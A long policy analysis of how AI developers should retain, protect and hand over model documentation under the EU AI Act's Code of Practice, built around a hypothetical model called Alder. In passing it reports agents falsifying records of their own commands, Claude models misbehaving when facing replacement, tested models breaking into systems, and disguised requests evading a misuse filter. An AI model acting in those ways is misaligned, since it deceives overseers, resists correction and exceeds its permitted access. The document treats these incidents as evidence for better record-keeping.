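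Anyone who has a model's weights can test it again. Once a model that was available only through an API is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can test it. If the company has also deleted the weights, the old transcripts could be the only evidence of how the model behaved. The case for keeping evaluation records longer is therefore stronger for closed models, while the case for keeping information about training data is stronger for open ones.

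Researchers may also find new ways to analyse old records. By 2040, they might be able to reliably detect deception in a model's written reasoning, and could then check transcripts from 2026 to find out when such behaviour began. This would be valuable, but the Code gives researchers no access to a company's private file, so a longer retention period would achieve little without a rule on who may use the records. If society wants a historical archive of AI models, funding it publicly would be fairer than extending a rule meant for regulators.

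### Other ways to set the period

The simplest change would be to count from withdrawal, as the third draft did. This would close most of the gap between retention and fines. But ten years from withdrawal would be excessive for many records, and companies would not know the deletion date when they created the file. Counting from release lets a company calculate that date on the first day.

Withdrawal can also be difficult to date. A company may stop selling a model to the public but keep running it for a few business customers or use it internally. The second draft had an imperfect but usable definition, which treated a model as retired once it was "no longer made available on the market". For a downloadable model, that could mean the day the provider removes the download, even if other websites still offer copies.

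A better rule would be to keep records until ten years after release or five years after withdrawal, whichever is later. A developer that withdrew a model within five years would still keep its records for ten years after release. For Alder, the period would end in October 2038, on the same day as the Commission's deadline for taking its first step towards a fine. The five-year period after withdrawal, which resembles New York's original formula, would also protect the records of a model that stays on the market for more than ten years.

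This rule would need a second part that bars companies from deleting relevant records once they know of an investigation or a legal claim. Companies in many countries already follow such a rule when they expect a lawsuit. The second part would deal with fines under the ten-year ceiling without making every company keep everything for longer. The Commission would have to notify the provider when it begins an investigation, because a provider that didn't know of one could still delete its records.

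Another possibility is to set different periods for different records. The Code already does this for incidents, and the arguments above suggest going further:

| Record | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, integration, mitigations and key decisions | Ten years from release or five from withdrawal, whichever is later | Covers the Commission's ordinary period for fines |
| Evaluation results and harmless transcripts | The same, or until the end of the period for any later model that relies on them | Later safety comparisons depend on them |
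| Hazardous transcripts | Ten years from release, then deletion unless an investigation or claim is open | Their danger may not fade |
| Raw logs with personal data | Five years, with identifying details removed where possible | Privacy |
| Origin of the training data for downloadable models | 25 years | People may still be running copies |

The table is more precise than a single rule but easier to misapply. One document can belong in two rows, and a developer that deletes its raw logs after five years may be unable to explain a decision based on them. For a small company, the combined rule for the whole file would probably be better, with exceptions only for personal data and hazardous transcripts.

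The EU could make either change without amending the AI Act, because the Act doesn't set the provider's own retention period. The chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Signatories can keep records longer without waiting for a review, because Measure 10.1 sets only a minimum. Alder's developer could adopt the combined rule in its own policy now and keep the file until October 2038.

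## Keeping the records readable, intact and secure

If Alder's developer keeps its file until October 2036, people who never worked on the model may have to open and understand ten-year-old records. The Code gives little guidance on making this possible. Measure 1.3, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires signatories to control the quality and integrity of the documented information and protect it from unintended alterations. It encourages them to follow "established protocols and technical standards" but doesn't name any.

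Measure 1.3, which requires companies to protect records from alteration, is in the Transparency chapter, and Measure 10.1 in the safety chapter has no similar requirement. A company that signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, has agreed to keep its detailed descriptions for ten years but not to protect them from alteration. Applying Measure 1.3 to the whole file would still be sensible, because a regulator has little reason to trust a record that anyone in the company could have edited.

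### A standard for long-term archives

The best-known standard for digital preservation is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), published as ISO 14721. Space agencies developed it so that data from their missions would stay usable after the engineers had retired. It applies to any period long enough for changes in technology or in the readers to matter, which in AI includes ten years.

Under OAIS, an archive keeps each file together with the information people need to interpret it. Suppose a results file from Alder's virology test contains the row "17, 1, 0, B2". The engineer who wrote it knows that 17 is the task, 1 and 0 mean the first virologist accepted the answer and the second rejected it, and B2 is the prompt. Nobody else will know this in 2036 unless the engineer wrote it down.

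The archive must also decide who its readers are and what they already know. For a model file, the reader is probably an engineer at the AI Office who understands language models but has never seen the company's internal tools. For each item, that reader needs a permanent identifier, a history of the item's origin and later handling, an account of how it relates to other records (such as the release decision that relied on it), evidence that nobody has changed it, and the rules on who may see it.

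OAIS doesn't prescribe file formats or software, so a company can use its vocabulary and still end up with files that nobody can open.

### What can go wrong in ten years

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A file format dies | Current programs can't open the file, or they lose its tables | Save data as plain text, CSV or JSON and documents as PDF/A, next to the originals |
| The software environment vanishes | The test code stops because a package is missing, or runs and gives a different score | Save the code, the packages it uses and an image of the whole environment |
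| The company that runs a grading model retires it | The API rejects the request | Save every grade with its explanation, and a sample that people graded |
| Websites change | A rerun of a test with web search finds different pages | Save the pages and tool results that the model received |
| Staff leave | Nobody can explain an abbreviation or approve access | Name a custodian and a deputy for each part of the file, with a written handover |
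| The company merges with another | Staff find two "final" versions, or the new owner's system deletes old files automatically | Stop all deletion until someone has moved the records and checked them |
| The company fails | The cloud provider closes the account over unpaid bills | Pay an outside custodian in advance to hold a copy |
| A disk decays or someone loses an encryption key | A hash no longer matches, or the file won't decrypt | Keep several copies, and back up the keys separately |

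An environment image contains a program and the libraries it needs, but it still depends on a particular type of chip and its drivers. If those are no longer available by 2036, an engineer may have to rewrite the test from scratch, so the file also needs a description of the method in plain language.

A model used as a grader will almost certainly be retired within ten years. OpenAI regularly retires older models, which are then no longer available through its standard API. Suppose Alder's developer used such a model to grade 5,000 answers, and virologists also graded 200 of them. The model agreed with the virologists on 190. If a replacement grader in 2033 agrees with them on 188, it is about as good as the original. If it agrees on only 150, a different score in a rerun could come from the grader and not from Alder. The developer can make this comparison only if it has kept the virologists'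 grades.

The developer may never have held some of the records. Under the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories must not undermine the integrity of outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. An outside evaluator repeated 20 of Alder's virology tasks, so the developer needs either permission to keep those transcripts or a contract under which the evaluator keeps them until October 2036, though a small evaluator could go out of business before then.

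Company failure is the hardest problem for a policy to solve, because the people who wrote it will have left. For high-risk AI systems, Article 18 of the AI Act requires member states to decide how documentation stays available if a provider goes bankrupt. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. A foreign provider's EU representative should still have its copy of the Annex XI documentation, but probably not the transcripts or meeting minutes.

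### Showing that nobody has changed the records

Changing a single character in one of Alder's transcripts produces a completely different hash. But someone who can edit the transcript can often also edit a list of hashes stored beside it, so the developer needs evidence outside its control.

A trusted timestamp provides that evidence. The developer sends only the file's hash to a timestamping company, which adds the time and signs the result. Anyone with the file can later check that it existed in that exact form by that date. EU law presumes that the date and time on a "qualified" timestamp are accurate, so anyone who disputes them has to prove they are wrong.

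A developer can cover ten million transcripts with one timestamp. It hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, which it timestamps. This takes 24 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes and 24 rounds are enough for 2^24, or about 17 million, transcripts. To prove that a particular transcript belongs to the set, the developer supplies the transcript and the 24 hashes needed to recompute the final hash. Those 24 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

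Hashing methods also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a method then still widely used. A developer should be ready to hash its records again with a newer method, and get a new timestamp, before the old method becomes unreliable.

Append-only storage lets people add records but prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting them before a set date. This would stop a manager from quietly raising Alder's reported filter threshold after an incident.

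None of these methods shows that a record was true when it was saved. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified records of some of their own commands. If OpenAI had hashed and timestamped those transcripts afterwards, it would have preserved the false entries. Developers therefore have to hash each record as soon as possible after the system creates it.

### Testing retrieval every year

Extra copies help much less if nobody checks them. Suppose each copy of the file has a 1% chance per year of becoming unreadable, and the copies fail independently. These are the chances of losing the file within ten years:

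- one copy: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%
- three copies that nobody checks: 0.096^3 ≈ 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100
- three copies, with yearly checks and repairs: 10 × 0.01^3 = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

It is optimistic to assume that the three copies will fail independently. If one administrator account controls them all, a single mistake or attacker can destroy them together. Developers should keep at least one copy with a different storage company, under a separate account.

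A computer can check every hash, but an intact file may still be useless to the person who opens it. A good yearly test would therefore include people:

1. Someone outside the team picks 300 transcripts, one evaluation and one key decision at random. If 1% of the transcripts are unreadable, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300).
2. A custodian retrieves them from the slowest copy, decrypts them and checks the hashes.
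3. An engineer who didn't work on the evaluation recalculates its score from the transcripts.
4. Another employee explains the decision using only the file.
5. The custodian records how long each step took, what failed and who will fix it.

The third step is the most likely to go wrong. The engineer might calculate 58% when the record shows 60%, because nobody wrote down that one ambiguous task was counted as a pass. In 2027, the person who made that choice can probably still explain it.

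### Whether to keep the weights

Measure 10.1 doesn't require the records to include the model's weights. Weights are also absent from the safety chapter's list of material that a developer can give the AI Office to show that an evaluation is reproducible, such as data, code and details of the computing environment. Yet once a closed model leaves the market, nobody can rerun its tests without the weights.

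Old transcripts show only how the model answered the questions it was asked at the time. If researchers develop a better test for sandbagging in 2033, they can run it on Alder only if its developer still has the weights. A court would also need the weights to test whether Alder would usually have given a certain piece of advice.

Anthropic has made a public promise on this. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company undertakes to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons:

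- in tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement
- some users value particular models
- researchers can still learn from old models
- more speculatively, the models themselves might have preferences or experiences that matter morally

The promise would also help regulators, although their needs are not among the company's reasons for making it. It will probably last longer than the Code's ten years, unless the company fails. It covers "models", but the company doesn't specify whether that includes test versions, such as one with reduced refusal training, which a regulator might most want to examine.

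Keeping a model's weights is also different from keeping the model available. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and on request through the API. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for its other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

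Other developers seem to have promised less. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an equivalent commitment. In the post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of its developer forum asked for a clear policy on what happens to retired models' weights. Developers that release their weights, such as DeepSeek, need a policy less because other people will keep copies. These developers should still record a hash of the original so that a regulator in 2036 can distinguish it from the many modified versions.

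The main argument against keeping weights is that someone might steal them. Privacy is another, because the European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Both arguments are weaker for a developer that must protect newer, more capable models anyway. It makes sense to keep the weights of every version that an important evaluation or incident report relies on, and to delete the thousands of other checkpoints from training.

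To run Alder, engineers need its weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the code that runs the model, the system prompts and the numerical precision of each version. The developer should also save Alder's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts, with randomness switched off, before retiring the model. An engineer who restores it in 2033 can then run the same prompts and check whether the answers nearly match. If they don't, the restoration is faulty and any new test results would be misleading.

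### What storage costs

Alder has about a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 2 TB. Ten million transcripts of 200 kB take up another 2 TB. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, each set costs:

2,000 GB × $0.02 × 120 months = $4,800

One copy of both therefore costs $9,600 for the ten years. In late September 2026, Amazon charged $0.023 per gigabyte a month for standard storage in its main US region, which would make the total about $11,000. Its cheapest archive service charged $0.00099, for a total of about $475, but retrieval typically takes up to 12 hours, or up to 48 at the lowest retrieval price.

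Archive storage can cost more when records are kept as many small files. According to the pricing page for *Amazon S3*, Amazon's cloud storage service, the archive adds 40 KB of billable data to each stored object. For ten million separate transcripts, that costs about $260 over ten years, more than the $240 for the transcripts themselves. Moving them into the archive costs another $500 in request fees, and restoring them all at normal speed costs $1,000 in requests plus $40 for the data. Packing them into 10,000 bundles of 1,000 cuts the request fees for a full restore to about $1, but the developer then can't delete one person's transcript without rewriting a whole bundle.

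The sum also assumes that prices stay the same until 2036. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of both solid-state and hard drives. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the storage company raised prices on its hard-drive systems by up to 40%. If the price per gigabyte doubled after the first year and stayed there, storing Alder's weights would cost $9,120 instead of $4,800.

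The sum leaves out other costs, which are larger. The last two rows are based on assumed rates of $800 for a day's work and $3 for an hour's use of one chip.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two more copies of the weights and transcripts | $19,200 over ten years |
| Weights of three more versions of Alder, one copy each | $14,400 over ten years |
| A custodian who spends five days a year on the file | $40,000 over ten years |
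| Renting 16 chips for a week to rerun tests on Alder | About $8,000 each time |

Even so, the total is small for a company of this kind. Alder's main training run cost about $50 million at the same $3 an hour, so a developer can't credibly claim that it deleted the weights to save money. The custodian's time is the largest expense, and a company may be tempted to cut it once the model stops bringing in revenue.

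### Personal data in the file

Most evaluation transcripts contain no personal data, because the developer invented the prompts, but records of mitigation tests can contain it. To measure how often Alder's misuse filter raised false alarms, the developer ran it on 20,000 harmless messages that people had sent to an earlier assistant, and those people may have mentioned their illnesses or debts.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits how long the developer can keep such messages. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. A signatory of the Code might argue that it has a legal obligation to keep the messages for ten years, but that argument is weak because the Code is voluntary and Article 53 of the AI Act sets no retention period. A developer could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in proving that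 its filter worked, but it would then have to weigh that interest against the users' privacy.

Avoiding the conflict is usually easier. The developer could remove names and identifying details before the test, or write realistic substitutes and confirm that the filter gives similar results on them. If the company replaces each name with a code but can still look up who is who, the GDPR still applies to the data.

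Append-only storage is designed to prevent erasure, so a developer should keep personal data out of it and store only the hashes there. If the developer later erases a message, the remaining records still match the timestamp. The developer should also add a random value to each message before hashing it, and erase that value along with the message. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and find out whether it was in the file.

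### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override a company's deletion schedule, as OpenAI found in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against it. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether its answers had reproduced their articles, and OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would do this without an order. The judge then directed it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that privacy laws might require it to erase (Wang, 2025, *Order*). Within days the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI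 Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

This put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, which an American court order does not. The exception for legal claims may have helped, but it probably doesn't cover the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

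The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

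In November 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, and found that OpenAI had not explained how this endangered users' privacy when a protective order already limited the logs' use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026.

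The orders concerned users' chats, but a similar order could cover the logs and test data in a model's technical file. A developer can prepare by building a way to stop deletion for one category of records without stopping it for all. It should also record which country each log came from, because OpenAI could exclude the European logs from the order only if it knew which ones they were. The judge issued the broad order after OpenAI had failed to commit to a narrower one, so a company that can show how it would separate and anonymise the data has a better chance of avoiding an order to keep everything.

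### Protecting the file from thieves

A thief could use the same file a regulator needs to rerun Alder. Someone who stole only the weights would still have to work out how to run them, but the file would supply the architecture, the code and the environment. It would also list the disguised requests that got past the misuse filter.

The Code's security measures mainly concern the weights. The safety chapter calls for an internal register of every device that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, and strong encryption. It has no comparable list for the documentation. Alder's developer could extend these measures to the documentation file. Most people who read the file won't need the weights or the hazardous transcripts, so the developer could keep the weights, like the transcripts, in a separate store with its own key.

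Extra copies protect against loss but give thieves more targets. If each copy has a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years rises from about 10% with one copy to 26% with three (1 − 0.99^30). Encryption removes most of this risk because a stolen copy is unreadable without the key, but losing the key makes every copy unreadable to the developer too. The Code suggests storing keys on a security chip inside the computer, but few computers last ten years. The developer can split a backup key into five parts, any three of which can restore it, and give them to people in different departments. The yearly retrieval test should include restoring the key from those parts, because some of the five people will leave during the ten years.

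By 2036, Alder will very probably be less capable than models that people can freely download, so the Code's security commitment will no longer apply to it. The developer can then give the weights and architecture ordinary protection, but the hazardous transcripts should stay in their separate store.

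## Handing the file to a regulator and judging it

If the AI Office asks Alder's developer in March 2027 for its Measure 10.1 records, the developer has to find them, send them in a form the Commission accepts and protect the secrets in them. Officials then have to work out how far they can rely on the records.

### From a first conversation to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but it prefers to begin informally. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". In such a dialogue, officials could ask why Alder's misuse filter ignores web pages, and the developer could close the gap before anyone opened a case. If talking isn't enough, the Commission has stronger tools:

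| Step | What the Commission can do | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Ask questions informally | Decide how much to volunteer |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the technical documentation and other information it needs | Supply it by the deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | Give access to the model |
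| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Act on the request, or offer commitments that the Commission can make binding |
| Preliminary findings | Set out the breach it believes it has found | Reply in writing; the deadline must allow at least 21 days |
| Decision | Impose a fine or close the case | Pay, or go to the EU's Court of Justice |

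Under its July 2026 regulation on procedure, the European Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €4 billion could pay up to €120 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

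A fine would probably take a long time. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the new powers with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months, but none led to a fine in the first year.

### Answering a request for information

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no standard deadline. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons. If Alder's developer has timed its yearly retrieval tests, it can explain that it needs two days to restore the transcripts and eight to remove users' names, which is more convincing than a general complaint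 about the workload.

The European Commission requires digital delivery with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as not received if it can't open the file, can't verify the signature or finds malware. It must then inform the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. These rules come from a regulation that covers evaluations and fining proceedings, so they may not strictly apply to an earlier request, but a careful provider would follow them from its first reply.

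The malware rule could cause trouble for an honest developer. If Alder wrote working attack code during a cybersecurity evaluation, the Commission's scanner may reject the transcripts because they contain that code. The developer should warn officials in advance and agree on another way to deliver those files.

An answer can be true and still mislead. Suppose the AI Office asks how often harmful messages get past Alder's filter, and the developer answers "6%". That is the correct rate for plain harmful messages, but the developer also knows that the filter missed 35% of the disguised ones. A good answer would give both rates, the number of messages used to calculate each, and the date of the test. If the developer doesn't know something, it should say so and explain what is missing.

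Misleading answers carry the same maximum fine as other breaches. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for it. The Commission may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect or incomplete information.

Officials may have other evidence to compare with the answer. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. An engineer who worked on the filter, or the travel company whose booking agent bought the unwanted tickets, could already have given the office a different account of the same events.

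### Testing the model when documents are not enough

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. It may also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission can then ask for any access appropriate to the evaluation. This may include all the access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. Evaluators could get the source code, the weights, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs.

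Suppose the evaluators disguise 200 new harmful messages and Alder's filter misses 110 of them, or 55%. The developer recorded a miss rate of 35%. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The record could still be accurate, because the evaluators may have used disguises that nobody knew about when the developer ran its test. If the developer kept the original 200 messages, the evaluators can run those too. A result near 35% would support the old record and show that the filter is less effective against newer attacks.

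If the Commission still suspects a breach, it sends the provider preliminary findings. The provider may reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of supporting evidence that don't count towards the limit. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A provider given 21 days to reply can write a good argument but can't recreate two years of missing records. If the findings arrive on Friday 4 June 2027, for example, the period starts on the following Monday and would end on a Sunday, so the reply is due by Monday 28 June.

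### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Press reports from 26 August disagree on what the Commission asked. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

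- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they take outside safety recommendations into account
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies separately received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests to more than 30 companies covered safety, security and training. Mätzler's account is closer to Euractiv's, since it also describes a smaller group receiving additional questions on safety.

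Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. On copyright, the Commission sent formal requests to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer a formal request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

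The AI Office's later information requests concerned the summer's break-ins by models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews covered the requests in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. A blog post about that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

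It is unclear when the Commission sent these requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives October. But Bot Mutiny quotes Virkkunen mentioning security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the earlier letters.

The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January, Stanciuc writes. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although the Act has an exemption for research. If they do, the companies' risk assessments and incident logs will matter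 much more than their descriptions of architecture.

### Who else can read the file

Alder's file contains design secrets, hazardous transcripts and possibly users' messages. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential, and the experts it appoints must commit to doing the same. The text on the Future of Life Institute's website also requires authorities to secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The developer therefore can't rely on the Commission's copy. If officials close an inquiry in 2028 and delete the records, the developer must still keep its own file until October 2036.

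Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* lists trade secrets, public and national security, the conduct of legal proceedings, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits among the interests the article protects. But another online edition, *Article 78*, includes a paragraph that lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately.

Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and people disagree about whether this limit is too strict. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that it is, partly because the Act doesn't define the term. The problem seems smaller for the records in Measure 10.1, because Article 91 expressly allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers must draw up. A provider would struggle to argue that officials don't need those records, but a request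 for all ten million of Alder's transcripts would be easier to challenge.

Other companies' lawyers may also read parts of the file. Suppose the European Commission investigates a rival and uses test results from Alder's developer as a comparison. After receiving preliminary findings, the rival can ask for access to the case file. It gets redacted versions of the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally get every document in the case file unredacted, but they must accept strict terms and may not show the contents to their client. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances.

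The Commission may ask Alder's developer to identify its secrets, justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted copy. If the developer doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has one week to object. The developer can meet these deadlines much more easily if its engineers mark sensitive passages when they write them. Marking every page "confidential" would not help, because the Commission can ask for reasons for each part of a document.

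### What industry wanted changed

In April, CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) set out the technology industry's objections to the draft of these rules. The Commission adopted the final version in July.

| Subject | CCIA Europe's objection to the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days was too short; providers needed at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions for good reasons |
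| Length of the answer | The Commission should be able to waive the 50-page limit | 50 pages, not counting annexes |
| Access to the model | API access should come first; employee-level access would set a "dangerous precedent" | Employee-level access remains possible |
| Logging | The Commission should not be able to make providers switch off their logs | It can, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require |
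| Outside experts | Providers could not formally object, and the Commission did not have to verify experts' security | Providers can submit reasoned concerns; the Commission must assess experts' security before appointing them |
| Interim measures | The AI Act does not allow them for general-purpose models | The power remains |
| Disclosure of claimed secrets | One week to object was too short | Still one week |

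CCIA Europe got some of what it wanted on deadlines and experts, but little on access. Its members include large technology companies that would have to grant that access, so it has an interest in limiting it. Still, it is right that each extra person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft.

Evaluators would often need more than API access. Alder's developer tested a version with reduced refusal training to find out what the model could do, but the public API does not offer that version. Evaluators who could use only the API might measure Alder's refusals and learn little about its dangerous abilities. Testing on the developer's own computers could give them the access they need without anyone copying the weights.

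The dispute over logs is harder to settle. A developer that can read the evaluators' prompts can train the model to do well on them before the next test, but switching off the logs could let a thief enter unnoticed. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled testing environment that keeps the logs running. The Commission could go further and hold the logs itself, so that the developer couldn't read them. The developer should record when any pause in logging began and ended and who ordered it, because an unexplained gap will look suspicious in a later investigation.

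The legal objection to interim measures is that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself powers that the Act doesn't contain. If it blocks a model with such a measure, the provider could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether it exceeded its powers.

### A checklist for judging a file

The AI Act and the Code specify what a file must contain, but not how to tell a good file from a bad one. These five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

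| Question | Quick check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is it complete? | Compare the file with Measure 10.1 and Annex XI, then with the developer's release notes | Empty headings; phrases such as "industry-leading safeguards" in place of facts; no record of any failed test |
| Is it consistent? | Recalculate figures that appear in several documents | Different sizes, dates or scores with no explanation |
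| Can a reader trace claims to evidence? | Follow some safety claims back to the raw data | A percentage with no sample size; a score with no model version; a link to a deleted folder |
| Is it current? | Compare the latest entries with the latest changes to the model | A description of a filter that the developer has since replaced |
| Can staff retrieve it? | Ask for one transcript chosen at random | Only one employee can find it; the file won't open; its hash doesn't match |

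Figures that seem inconsistent can have a good explanation. Alder's form gives 2.8×10^25 training operations, but multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives 2.4×10^25. The difference comes from generating synthetic data, and the file passes if the developer has explained this. If nobody at the company can explain the difference, an official should wonder whether other figures have also gone unchecked.

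An official learns more by tracing claims to evidence than by counting headings, though it takes longer. Alder's safety case relies on the filter and the refusal training together stopping 86% of disguised requests. The official should be able to trace that figure to the joint test, in which 28 of 200 messages got past both safeguards, then to the 28 transcripts, and finally to the version of Alder and the filter threshold used in the test. If the transcripts are gone, the 86% may still be right, but the official has to trust the developer's count.

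An official can check a file without tracing every claim to its evidence. If 10% of the claims in a large file lack evidence, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^20). If only 1% lack evidence, the chance is 18%. A small sample will therefore usually expose a careless developer but can easily miss one false claim in an otherwise honest file. Officials should check the few claims on which the release decision depends, plus a random sample of the others.

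A signatory must write its four detailed descriptions in advance, so it is a bad sign if all four date from the week after the request arrived. A recent date on the record of key decisions is less worrying, because the Code lets signatories compile that record on request. The emails and minutes behind it should still date from the time of each decision.

Like STREAM, the checklist assesses the records, not the model. But without good records, officials are much less likely to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

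### What studies of public documents show

Researchers can't see the private files, so they study what developers publish. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed the training-data summary that the Act requires every provider to make public. They broke the official template into 242 items and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to important ones. They combined the scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension into a usefulness score.

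In January 2026, they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They then looked more widely and scored five documents:

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

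Smaller developers can evidently fill in the form well. Microsoft's low score is less clear evidence, because the company had not labelled its document as the required summary. Still, Microsoft answered the template's question about public data evasively, writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The missing summaries don't prove that the six large companies broke the law. Summaries for models released before August 2025 are not due until August 2027, although Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many major providers had released updated models since August 2025. The scores are limited because one researcher scored each document and another checked the result, which is less reliable than having two people score independently. A high score can also mean that a provider had little to disclose. Bria AI did well partly because it reported using only licensed data,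 and the template has few questions about licensed data.

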